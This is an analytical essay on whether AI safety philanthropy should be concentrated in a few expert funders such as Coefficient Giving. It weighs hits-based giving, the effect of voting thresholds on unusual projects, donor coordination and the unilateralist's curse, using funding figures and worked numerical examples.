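# The Case for Concentrated Expert Grantmaking in a Young Research Field

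## What concentrated expert grantmaking is, and how AI safety is funded

In concentrated expert grantmaking, one or a few funders hold most of a research field's money or make most of the decisions about how to spend it. These funders employ expert grantmakers to find, judge and shape grants in a field they know well. Public research agencies, by contrast, mostly invite applications and ask panels of academic referees to score them. In ordinary private charity, many donors each pick recipients for their own reasons.

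The arrangement tends to arise in small, new fields, where it takes little money to become the main funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), a few modest grants in the mid-2010s made the foundation, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, the largest backer of the young American campaign for more housebuilding. In 2015 it began funding AI safety, which is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Coefficient is still by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and people who have recently grown rich from AI companies are deciding whether to give through it, give by other routes or put their money into something new.

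### Money, decisions and advice

"Concentration" in grantmaking can refer to who provides the money, who decides on the grants, or whose information and advice the decision-makers rely on. One of these can be concentrated while another is not, though people often treat them as the same.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has many people decide how to give away one donor's money. In 2025 its money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and twelve evaluators in three separate tracks decided which applicants to recommend, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. SFF also gives around forty people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve faster grants. In regranting, a donor also gives budgets to several individuals, who each decide which grants to make. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 regrantors on that platform,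 who have together made 331 grants worth $5.1 million.

A few grantmakers can also control money given by many donors. About 2,000 people were giving through Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) when *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* appeared. Longview, which is now closing the fund, had six grantmakers working on AI and four on nuclear issues going into 2026.

Advice can also concentrate funding decisions, though its influence is harder to see. When Coefficient Giving published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its partnerships team was advising more than twenty individual donors with significant AI safety giving. Each donor still decides where their money goes, but if they all follow the same recommendations, their grants reflect a single judgment about what to fund.

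In global health, Coefficient has given around $1 billion to GiveWell, which researches charities and chooses the recipients itself. Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that this funding means GiveWell is no real counterweight to Coefficient and might even count as an extension of it. Lewars is a donor adviser with his own fund, and he declares the conflict of interest. He seems right about the money but less clearly right about judgement, because GiveWell's researchers make their own assessments and could disagree with Coefficient's.

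Counting organisations can also overstate the number of independent opinions among funders, because some funders share evaluators. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz both evaluated applications for SFF in 2025 and are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a funding round for several donors that launched in July 2026.

### Judging work in a preparadigmatic field

The word "preparadigmatic" goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he argued that scientists in normal periods work within a paradigm, and one function of a paradigm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, is to supply the puzzles that they try to solve. Kuhn used the term in more than one sense. The broadest, according to a guide to the book from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes in the whole network of theory,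 values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work. A preparadigmatic field does not have this yet. Its researchers do not agree on which problems matter, which methods are sound or what would count as success. (Kuhn meant his account for the natural sciences, so anyone who applies it to AI safety is borrowing it.)

The trouble for funders is practical. In computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are for computers, a paper usually proves a familiar type of result, such as a new algorithm or a proof that no fast algorithm exists. A trained reader can tell where the result fits and roughly how much it matters, so a referee can score a proposal fairly without sharing the applicant's hunches.

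In a preparadigmatic field, a low score may mean that the project is bad or only that the referee belongs to a rival school. Averaging several referees' scores may not help, since the average tends to favour projects that no school strongly dislikes. Track records are also a weaker guide, because researchers disagree about which earlier projects succeeded. Someone has to judge projects without standards the field has yet agreed on, and much of the argument over concentrated grantmaking is about who that should be.

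The label fits AI safety at least in that its researchers disagree about basic things. A central problem in the field is alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. People who disagree this much about how much of the problem is left will not rank grant proposals in the same order.

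However, Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that the main bottlenecks in technical safety work were now funding and talent, rather than useful research paradigms. More capable models had made experiments easier to do. If that is right, "preparadigmatic" describes experimental work on existing models less well than it used to, and arguments based on that label are weaker for such work than for more speculative research.

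### What an expert grantmaker does

A grant usually starts when someone sends in a proposal, often in answer to a public call describing the work a funder wants, or when the grantmaker approaches someone who has not applied. The grantmaker then reads the plan, questions the applicant, talks to people who know the work, and tries to judge whether the team can carry it out.

Proposals usually change during review. A grantmaker may ask for a budget that expands one strand of work and cuts another, tie the second year's money to a milestone, suggest a hire, or tell the applicant to be more ambitious. The grantmaker then writes a recommendation, which somebody else has to approve. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The fastest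 approval described in the post came twelve days after the first conversation. It was for an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

After making a grant, the grantmaker may advise on strategy, suggest possible recruits and introduce grantees to each other. When the grant comes up for renewal, the grantmaker reviews what the grantee did and recommends stopping, continuing or expanding the funding. Coefficient recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became, over a series of renewals, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme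 now runs several cohorts a year of around a hundred each. Coefficient chose this example itself, so it is weak evidence about its average grant.

Each of these people handles a lot of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who was recruiting at the time, expected a new hire on Coefficient's AI teams to move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. He also claimed that Coefficient's staff have seen the results of hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have private information about grantees that outsiders do not.

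Other funders mean something different by an expert. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one of its departing managers doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop deep views about a field. SFF's evaluators are also part-time. But Muehlhauser had information that made him doubt some of SFF's recent grants, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made them. So "expert" can mean someone who judges grants all year or a practitioner who does so for a few weeks, and each is likely to miss things the other notices.

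### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund runs a grant platform and publishes an ongoing count of the field's funders. The table shows how much nine of them gave in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | Mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures; staff find most grants themselves |
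| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | Tallinn's money in 2025; part-time evaluators |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Swiss nonprofit with an interest in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | Several donors' money, about one full-time employee; aims to fill urgent gaps fast |
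| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt; mostly academic research |
| Manifund | $6M | Open platform where donors and regrantors choose among public proposals |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | Small grants to individuals and new projects; around $5–6M a year until 2024 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |

The zero for the OpenAI Foundation refers to AI safety only. In December 2025 the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States, as the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records. Its programme on "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models, came later, and Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, sets out the thinking behind it. (Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme.)

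The figures in the table add up to about $566 million. Coefficient's part of that is 72%, nearly seven times Longview's.

The figures are too rough to trust to the second digit. Manifund warns that many are best guesses from public information and that some money may appear in two rows. One likely overlap is the $1.75 million in 2025 grants that the Tactical Opportunities Fund made through Manifund, whose own total for that year was only about $5.9 million. The main table also lacks a 2025 figure for Astralis, a pooled fund active in Europe and Asia, and leaves out the Future of Life Institute's roughly $7 million in grants. The count covers only grantmakers, so it excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Coefficient's 72% is a share of listed philanthropy, and its share of all safety research funding must be lower.

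Coefficient Giving's own totals do not match Manifund's. By its count, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient also directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that figure covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and more than $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures.

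Coefficient's total of $351 million and Manifund's total of $409 million differ in what they count. Manifund added up the 2025 grants on two of Coefficient's public fund pages, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. The second sum may well include grants that have little to do with AI. Coefficient counted commitments by subject and did not state in its post whether they include grants for AI policy.

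The public pages are incomplete too. They show 189 grants for 2025 in the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund, whereas Coefficient's technical safety team alone reports more than 200 that year, worth $157 million. The 2025 total for the GCR fund also dropped by $12 million during the autumn of 2026, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. The choice of figure has little effect on Coefficient's share, which is 69% if the table uses $351 million instead of $409 million, and 67% if it uses the $324.3 million alone.

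A funder's name does not always identify the source of its money, either. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to SFF's main round and supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended in that round. SFF's evaluators are independent of Coefficient, but almost half the money came from Moskovitz, whose fortune also backs Coefficient.

Supporters of concentration argue that in such a young field, a few well-informed funders with a coherent strategy can find what is missing and build it better than many separate donors could. Opponents, including Lewars, answer that when most groups depend on one funder, the field neglects whatever that funder overlooks, and much of the field would fail if the funder collapsed or were disgraced. An intermediate position is to keep the expert grantmakers but have several strong funders, or several independent decision-makers over the same money,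 so that a good project rejected by one could still be funded by another.

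## The case for concentration: expert judgment and unconventional bets

One argument for concentrated funding is about who can recognise a good project when a field has no agreed standards, and who will act on that knowledge. Its supporters would put it roughly like this:

1. Outsiders struggle to recognise good projects in a young field.
2. Knowledge of people and past grants accumulates with volume, so someone who has made hundreds of grants sees things that an occasional donor misses.
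3. A few successes carry most of the value, so missing one of them costs more than funding many failures.
4. A committed funder can back a project that a committee would refuse.

If these claims are true, most of a young field's money should come from a few funders who know it well and let their staff act on their own judgment. Holden Karnofsky is the main source of the claims about rare successes and timid committees. He led Open Philanthropy in 2016, when he published "Hits-based giving" on its website.

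### Hits-based giving

A funder that gives this way accepts that most of its grants will fail because it expects a few very large successes to make up for the failures. Karnofsky reasoned from expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. By that measure, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so a high risk of failure is not in itself a reason to reject a grant. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

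In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) took this to mean that 90% of grants have no impact, and offered $1,500 for a study of the real hit rate. Karnofsky's claim was slightly weaker, since he said only what Open Philanthropy would consider and that he suspected much of the best philanthropy fails.

He expected risky grants to do better overall for three reasons. First, some past philanthropic gambles had enormous results. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Second, philanthropists have less money than governments or investors but don't need to make a profit or persuade a wide public, which gives them an advantage in funding early, unproven ideas. Third, venture capital, which must also divide money among uncertain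 projects, already depends on a few huge successes for its returns.

The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that he might be looking only at survivors, and answered that these donors would have been on anyone's short list of major philanthropists in their fields. That answer helps a little, but we can't tell from it how many of their other grants failed.

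He drew some unusual rules for making decisions from this. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, since ideas with strong evidence have usually been well funded already. It would listen to experts without deferring to them, and would take sides when they disagreed, though he thought it a bad sign if no experienced person shared its view. He wanted as few people as possible to set strategy and approve grants, arguing that a compromise among many people with different outlooks tends to be reasonable and defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary. At the time, he and Cari Tuna both had to approve every grant, but the long-term plan was to leave each cause to the one person who knew most about it.

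Outsiders might find Karnofsky's rule on written justification the hardest to accept. He worried that staff who had to defend a grant in public would avoid any whose case was complicated or rested on years of conversations, so other staff wrote the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Open Philanthropy would still publish its main reasons and doubts, but these might not convince readers who didn't already trust it. Karnofsky accepted that the organization would often look overconfident and underinformed, and that it would sometimes be both. The safeguards he offered were honesty, openness about uncertainty and serious study of the opposing case. A funder can have all of these good habits and still pick badly, so we need separate evidence on whether expert grantmakers choose well.

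The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. Coefficient now expects many grants to perform about as well as forecast. It suspects that its own estimates tend to be optimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer options. Grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track how their forecasts turn out. Coefficient also declines projects when it isn't sure what success would look like. That rule is sensible for a housing campaign, but it fits poorly with the first premise, because researchers in a preparadigmatic field disagree about what success would look like. The rule could exclude some of the speculative work that hits-based giving was supposed to protect.

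The successes Coefficient lists are impressive. It began funding David Baker's protein design laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Animal welfare groups it supported won cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 companies. It also lists disappointments, including malaria research that has not yet saved lives and a push for pandemic preparedness money, most of which governments never authorised. None of the listed successes is in AI safety, where a hit is much harder to define.

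### What voting does to odd projects

Suppose three experts independently review an odd but excellent project, and each has a 30% chance of backing it. If one expert has full discretion, the project has a 30% chance of funding. If at least two of the three must agree, the chance is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. If all three must agree, it is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

The same arithmetic gives a different answer for other kinds of project:

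| Project | Each expert's chance of saying yes | One expert decides | Majority of three | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but excellent | 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Excellent and easy to like | 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| Poor | 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

A majority vote helps a project that most experts like and hurts one that most of them don't. It also screens out poor projects much better than a lone expert does. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described the general trade-off in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). When a committee of a given size requires more agreement, it approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

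Which error matters more depends on how valuable the best projects are. Suppose that of 1,000 proposals, 10 are odd but excellent and 990 are poor. One expert deciding each case funds about 3 excellent projects and 99 poor ones, while a committee deciding by majority vote funds about 2.2 excellent ones and 28 poor ones. The expert therefore funds an extra 0.84 of an excellent project but makes 72 more grants. If every grant costs the same and poor projects achieve nothing, this is worthwhile only if an excellent project is worth more than about 86 times the cost of a grant. If it is worth only ten times that cost, the committee is clearly the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they show how heavily the case for discretion depends on the third premise.

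The choice also depends on whether the funder is short of money or experts. A funder that can afford only 30 grants should prefer the committee, because a much larger share of the grants it approves are excellent. But the committee needs up to three readings of each proposal, so a funder with plenty of money and few experts would do better to have each expert read different proposals and decide alone. Coefficient Giving reports being in that position, with staff time as the main limit on its work.

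Venture capital firms seem to have reached a similar view. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms, and 35 responded. For a startup's first round of funding, 60% of those that responded let a single partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30% do so unless someone vetoes it. For the next stage, only 20% of the same firms let a single partner decide, and the share is lower still for mature companies.

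The paper's explanation depends on how quality is distributed. Each partner in the model sees a different feature of a startup, such as its technology or its managers. If feature values are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values dominate the total, an outstanding startup usually has one extraordinary strength and several mediocre features. Only the partner who sees that strength will be excited. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, an outstanding startup is good in most respects, and the partners can identify it by ordinary voting.

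In a worked example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of at least one tenfold return was 55.7% when any one partner could approve a deal, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity. The single-approval rule is looser than assigning each application to one person, because any of the five partners can approve a deal. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Catching outliers*, the version *The Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, and add that more consensus is better when values are less skewed.

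The lesson for grantmaking is weaker than the example suggests because people change how they vote when the rule changes. In the venture capital model, partners say yes more readily when a project needs more votes. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) likewise describes people becoming less inclined to vote in favour when the threshold is lowered. So the 0.3 in the example would not stay fixed, and the gap between 30% and 2.7% is probably too wide.

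Favouritism is a more serious worry. In the model of Malenko and colleagues, letting one champion decide stops being the best rule once partners gain enough personally from pushing their own projects. Karnofsky openly acknowledged this risk. He lived with friends who shared his interests, and he thought that barring friends from advising him or seeking grants would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He relied instead on disclosing such ties to decision-makers, deliberately seeking counterarguments and consulting staff without those ties. A venture firm can take the same precautions, but it can also eventually use financial returns to judge the projects each partner favoured.

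### What concentration adds to discretion

These arguments concern how freely an expert can decide, not how many funders there are. A single dominant funder could send every grant to a committee, while a hundred donors could each decide alone. An unconventional project would have a better chance of funding if it could apply to three independent funders, each with a 30% chance of saying yes, than if it could apply to just one such funder. Karnofsky said he was more optimistic about individuals pursuing ideas that excite them, with the better ideas gaining support over time, than about people agreeing in advance on what to pursue. That can be read as an argument for many funders at least as naturally as one for concentration.

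So concentration has to add something else, and the clearest candidate is scale. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a month-old nonprofit called Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. The other eight funders in Manifund's count gave about $157 million to AI safety combined in all of 2025.

Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect that a superintelligent system will behave as intended, and wants to find them before anyone trains one. It combines mathematical theory with experiments and plans to automate much of the research. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and describe their research programme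 as a set of bets "all of which could fail".

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is the base, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to researchers elsewhere. Coefficient is the only initial funder. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

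This is a large bet on research that may not work, but it is weak evidence of skill at spotting hidden talent. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at a government institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Plenty of outsiders could have recognised him as a strong candidate, but few others could have supplied that much money that quickly.

Several donors could have pooled their money instead, but if each had to be convinced before the project could start, the project would have faced something close to the unanimity rule. If most of them had followed a trusted lead donor, that donor's judgment would still have decided for everyone. Pooling can still work when a project can begin with part of its budget and add donors later, as many research groups can.

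The money could also have gone to several smaller groups. Resolution argues that researchers in different areas combine ideas faster when they work together every day, and that one organisation can spread the cost of the security it may need to get access to the most advanced models. It also expected that a single large organisation would find it easier to raise money, though this advantage has more to do with funders than with research. It admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced people by recruiting researchers whom other new groups need. It is far too early to tell whether the grant was a good one.

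The need for full-time specialists is a weaker reason for concentration. A donor who gives a few hundred thousand dollars a year can't employ one, but Longview employs several while giving far less than Coefficient. A funder has to be above a certain size to employ specialists, but it doesn't have to be far larger than the rest.

The value of pooled information is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving has made more than 6,000 grants across all its causes, and Muehlhauser defends its judgment by citing its long record in AI and its private knowledge of grantees. But grantmakers learn slowly from hits-based giving. Suppose one grantmaker has a true hit rate of 10% and another has 5%. After 20 grants each, the better one still has a 12% chance of having no hits at all, against 36% for the worse one, so nobody could reliably tell from their records which was better. A grantmaker writing in the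 Stanford Social Innovation Review accepts that hits-based grants allow less learning over time, but argues that the possible upside can make up for it.

The second and third premises are therefore in tension, because the more the value depends on rare hits, the less grantmakers can learn from any one past grant. This is a reason to pool results from hundreds of grants, which favours a large funder or several funders who share their records. Experience probably helps most with things grantmakers can learn sooner, such as whether a team hires well or finishes what it starts.

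A commenter on Muehlhauser's hiring post, who has evaluated for SFF, questioned how much that private knowledge matters. He pointed out that SFF takes on part-time evaluators for a month or two, and that they move millions of dollars using common sense. He asked why Coefficient needs so many more experts if that approach works, and whether SFF should stop using it if it doesn't.

Muehlhauser replied that good groups can have unmet needs for ordinary reasons. Some want money from other donors, or have uses for more money that fall below Coefficient's funding bar. Others have only recently become able to spend more, or are waiting for staff to reach them. Most of his explanation was about limited time and a high bar, and his private doubts about some of SFF's grants were a small part of it. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which explanation applied to which applicant. This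 would give the field some of the benefit of pooling information while funders kept their money separate, though people may be less candid about their colleagues if they expect their comments to be shared.

The last possible advantage is the ability to absorb losses. With a 10% hit rate, a donor who makes five grants has a 59% chance of seeing no hits, while a funder who makes fifty has a 0.5% chance. The expected number of hits is the same whether ten donors make five grants each or one funder makes fifty, but a small donor who sees five failures may well give up or switch to safer projects. *Most donors get risk wrong*, by a donation adviser, finds that donors who hold their AI wealth at enormous risk are often extremely risk-averse when they give it away. If so, large funders help because their donors are steadier, and a group of equally steady small donors could do the same.

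### When the dominant funder grows cautious

The argument so far assumes that the large funder will back what others refuse, but it may not, because a famous donor has a reputation to protect and gets blamed for whatever goes wrong. Oliver Habryka of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure makes this charge in a podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. By his account, Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which sharply limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka claims that a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, since staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledge that the episode is one-sided.

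Some of the restrictions are public. In *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation announced that it would leave several smaller areas, worth less than 5% of its yearly giving, and would not expand into new causes by default. Open Philanthropy commented under the post that it would now set a higher bar for grants that might use up the donors' limited time and attention, and that its staff would face more constraints. Its staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. The post was updated again in October 2025, so these limits may have changed.

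That is a problem for the fourth premise. An expert can have wide discretion over scientific questions and very little over anything that might embarrass the donor. Coefficient's recent grants don't resolve the question, because the Resolution grant is bold in size and scientific ambition but carries little obvious risk of scandal.

Supporters of concentration can reply that the alternatives are timid too. Government agencies answer to voters, and committee members may fear blame as much as any donor does. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) models a panel whose members lose esteem if they vote for an innovation that then fails, as a drug regulator's advisers might. It finds that even a small penalty of this kind makes a large panel almost certain to reject the innovation when members simply vote. Karnofsky, in his essay, refused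 to avoid controversy, partly because other funders had neglected the contraceptive pill for being controversial. On this view, a single determined donor is still the most likely source of money for an unpopular idea.

Moskovitz has objected to calling these burdens "PR." He thinks someone has to spend time and energy defending controversial grants, and he would like more donors to share that work. Open Philanthropy similarly said that more funders would reduce the burden on Good Ventures. This is a fair answer to the charge of timidity, but it also amounts to admitting that a dominant funder's willingness to make controversial grants is limited, and that the remedy is other funders.

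Other funders can only fill a gap if they know about it. One commenter on lukeprog's *Quick takes* discussed the possibility that Good Ventures would not pay for right-of-centre policy work. The commenter didn't blame a donor for declining to fund things that conflict with its values, but thought that a funder this important should say so openly. Someone who cares about the neglected area might then decide to earn money to donate to it, and someone about to change careers would know that the largest source of funding was closed to them. A small donor can keep such limits private without doing much harm, since applicants can apply elsewhere.

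## The case for concentration: coordination and quality control

The chance to apply elsewhere protects good projects from one funder's blind spots, but it also lets applicants with bad projects keep trying until a funder says yes. When a field has many donors, they also have to work out who will pay for what. Supporters of concentration can point to these problems without claiming that large funders are better judges than small ones. Even if all the donors were equally wise and well-meaning, they might choose a worse set of grants by deciding separately than any one of them would choose if it made all the decisions.

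### What uncoordinated donors get wrong

The simplest mistake is funding the same budget twice. Two donors who admire the same group may each cover its budget for the year, leaving it with more money than it can use well while another group goes short. Public records don't always prevent this, because money can pass through several intermediaries. Manifund may have counted some money twice for the same reason.

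Donors who know about each other can make the opposite mistake. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will fill it, they can give their own money to something else, so each has a reason to keep quiet and wait. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes a worse outcome, in which each donor leaves their shared favourite to the other and funds a second choice, so the favourite gets nothing.

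In a real case that year, a donor privately told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise about $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would still have ended up with $6.3 million, and the gift would in effect have freed money for other charities. If the donor had said nothing and given late, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, partly so that donors would keep telling it their plans.

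A dominant funder doesn't solve this problem while smaller donors remain, and it can make their position worse. Good Ventures expected to give GiveWell's top charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. If it had waited until the end of the year and topped up each charity to its target, individual donors' choices would have made almost no difference, so it announced its grants first.

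Another option was "splitting", in which the large donor pays only a fixed share of each gap. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) explains that if the unfilled gap carries over to the next year, small donors' gifts still partly replace the large donor's money. If the large donor always pays half, a small donor who gives $100 this year makes next year's gap $100 smaller, so the large donor pays $50 less. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, also objected that splitting treated other donors as opponents before they had done anything to deserve it. According to a note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures changed its approach in 2016 and now sets a budget that doesn't depend on the charities' gaps.

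Gaps between portfolios are harder to spot, because nobody decides to create them. Suppose one donor funds technical research and another funds policy. A group that explains technical results to regulators might be a second choice for both, and neither would be making an obvious mistake by turning it down. Someone responsible for both areas would be more likely to notice the gap.

A small group of grantmakers can also share private information more easily. In a comment on MathiasKB's *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022), Charles He compared large grants to hiring, where employers rely on private references because a written profile leaves out so much. He thought three to five close colleagues could exchange this kind of information much more easily than a group of a hundred. This is a good argument for small teams, though several small teams could each work this way.

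### One portfolio

A single funder can avoid duplication and gaps by asking where each additional dollar would do the most good. Suppose a field has three projects and $6 million to spend, and each additional million achieves less than the one before. The table shows the value of each million in arbitrary units.

| Project | First million | Second million | Third million | Fourth million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
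| A | 12 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to give $3 million to A, $2 million to B and $1 million to C, for a total value of 42. The last million in each project is then worth 4, and moving a million from any one project to another would lower the total. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

Now suppose the money is split between two donors, who have $3 million each and agree on every number in the table. If each ignores the other, each gives $2 million to A and $1 million to B. A then gets $1 million more than it can use and C gets nothing, so the total falls to 38. If each instead assumes that the other will pay for A because it is clearly the best project, each gives $2 million to B and $1 million to C. A then gets nothing, and the total is 19.

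But the donors don't have to merge to fix this. If one of them gives first and publishes its grants, the other can see that each project still has a use for one more million, and together they reach 42. They need to know each other's plans in time and to agree roughly on the numbers. A single funder automatically knows its own plans, but it still has to work out the numbers.

This is the hard part because the funder has to know what the third million would achieve, not just that a project is good. It also has to predict what other donors will give and compare very different results in one unit. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy did this in global health. Its unit was the benefit of an extra $1 of income for a year to someone earning $50,000. Open Philanthropy assumed that a given percentage rise in income is worth the same to anyone, so $1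 to someone earning $500 counts a hundred times as much. It then set an exchange rate between income and years of healthy life.

Oehlsen applies the method to health and poverty but not to the global catastrophic risks portfolio. AI safety has no agreed way to compare the value of a trained researcher, a better test for deception and a new law. A funder could try to express all three as reductions in the chance of catastrophe, but experts disagree widely about how large that chance is. The value of one research method may also depend on how many people already work on the others, which a simple table can't show.

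Planning helps a funder make better use of what it knows, but it doesn't make up for not knowing much. Bad numbers can do more harm than bad coordination. If the single funder had the numbers for A and C the wrong way round, its planned portfolio would be worth 30, less than the 38 that two uncoordinated donors got with the right numbers. Two uncoordinated donors who shared the mistake would get only 18.

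### The unilateralist's curse

When one donor rejects a plan, the applicant can take it to the next. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of using a pair of fallible evaluators. In one, either evaluator can approve a project alone, so a rejected project gets a second chance. In the other, both must approve it. The trade-off is the same as in choosing a committee's voting rule.

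A second chance is better than a second veto if projects that split the evaluators are worth funding on average; otherwise, the veto is better. The case for the veto gets stronger as bad projects become more common and as their losses grow relative to the gains from good ones. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring the second chance were more plausible. But they were comparing whole economies, where a bad project mostly loses its backers' money.

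In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider projects that can harm everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done it, and it took only one person who thought it was harmless. They call the general pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful projects go ahead too often. This happens even if everyone is unbiased and trying to serve the common good.

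Suppose a project has a true value of −1. Each funder's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A funder approves the project if its estimate is above zero, so it approves wrongly whenever the error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If *N* funders judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*, or 58% for five funders and 82% for ten. The average of ten estimates would usually be close to the true value, but whether the project gets funded depends on the highest estimate.

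A good project is more likely to be funded when there are more funders. If its true value is +1, a single funder will turn it down 16% of the time, but five independent funders will all turn it down only about once in 10,000.

Moving from one funder to five therefore funds about 16 more of every 100 good projects and 42 more of every 100 harmful ones. If a good project does as much good as a harmful one does harm, five separate funders do better only when good projects outnumber harmful ones by more than about 2.6 to one. With 80 good projects and 20 harmful ones, the five funders achieve a net value of 68 and the single funder 64. With 60 good and 40 harmful, the five achieve 37 and the single funder 44. The case for a single funder depends on how common harmful projects are, how much harm they do and how much the field loses when it misses a good one.

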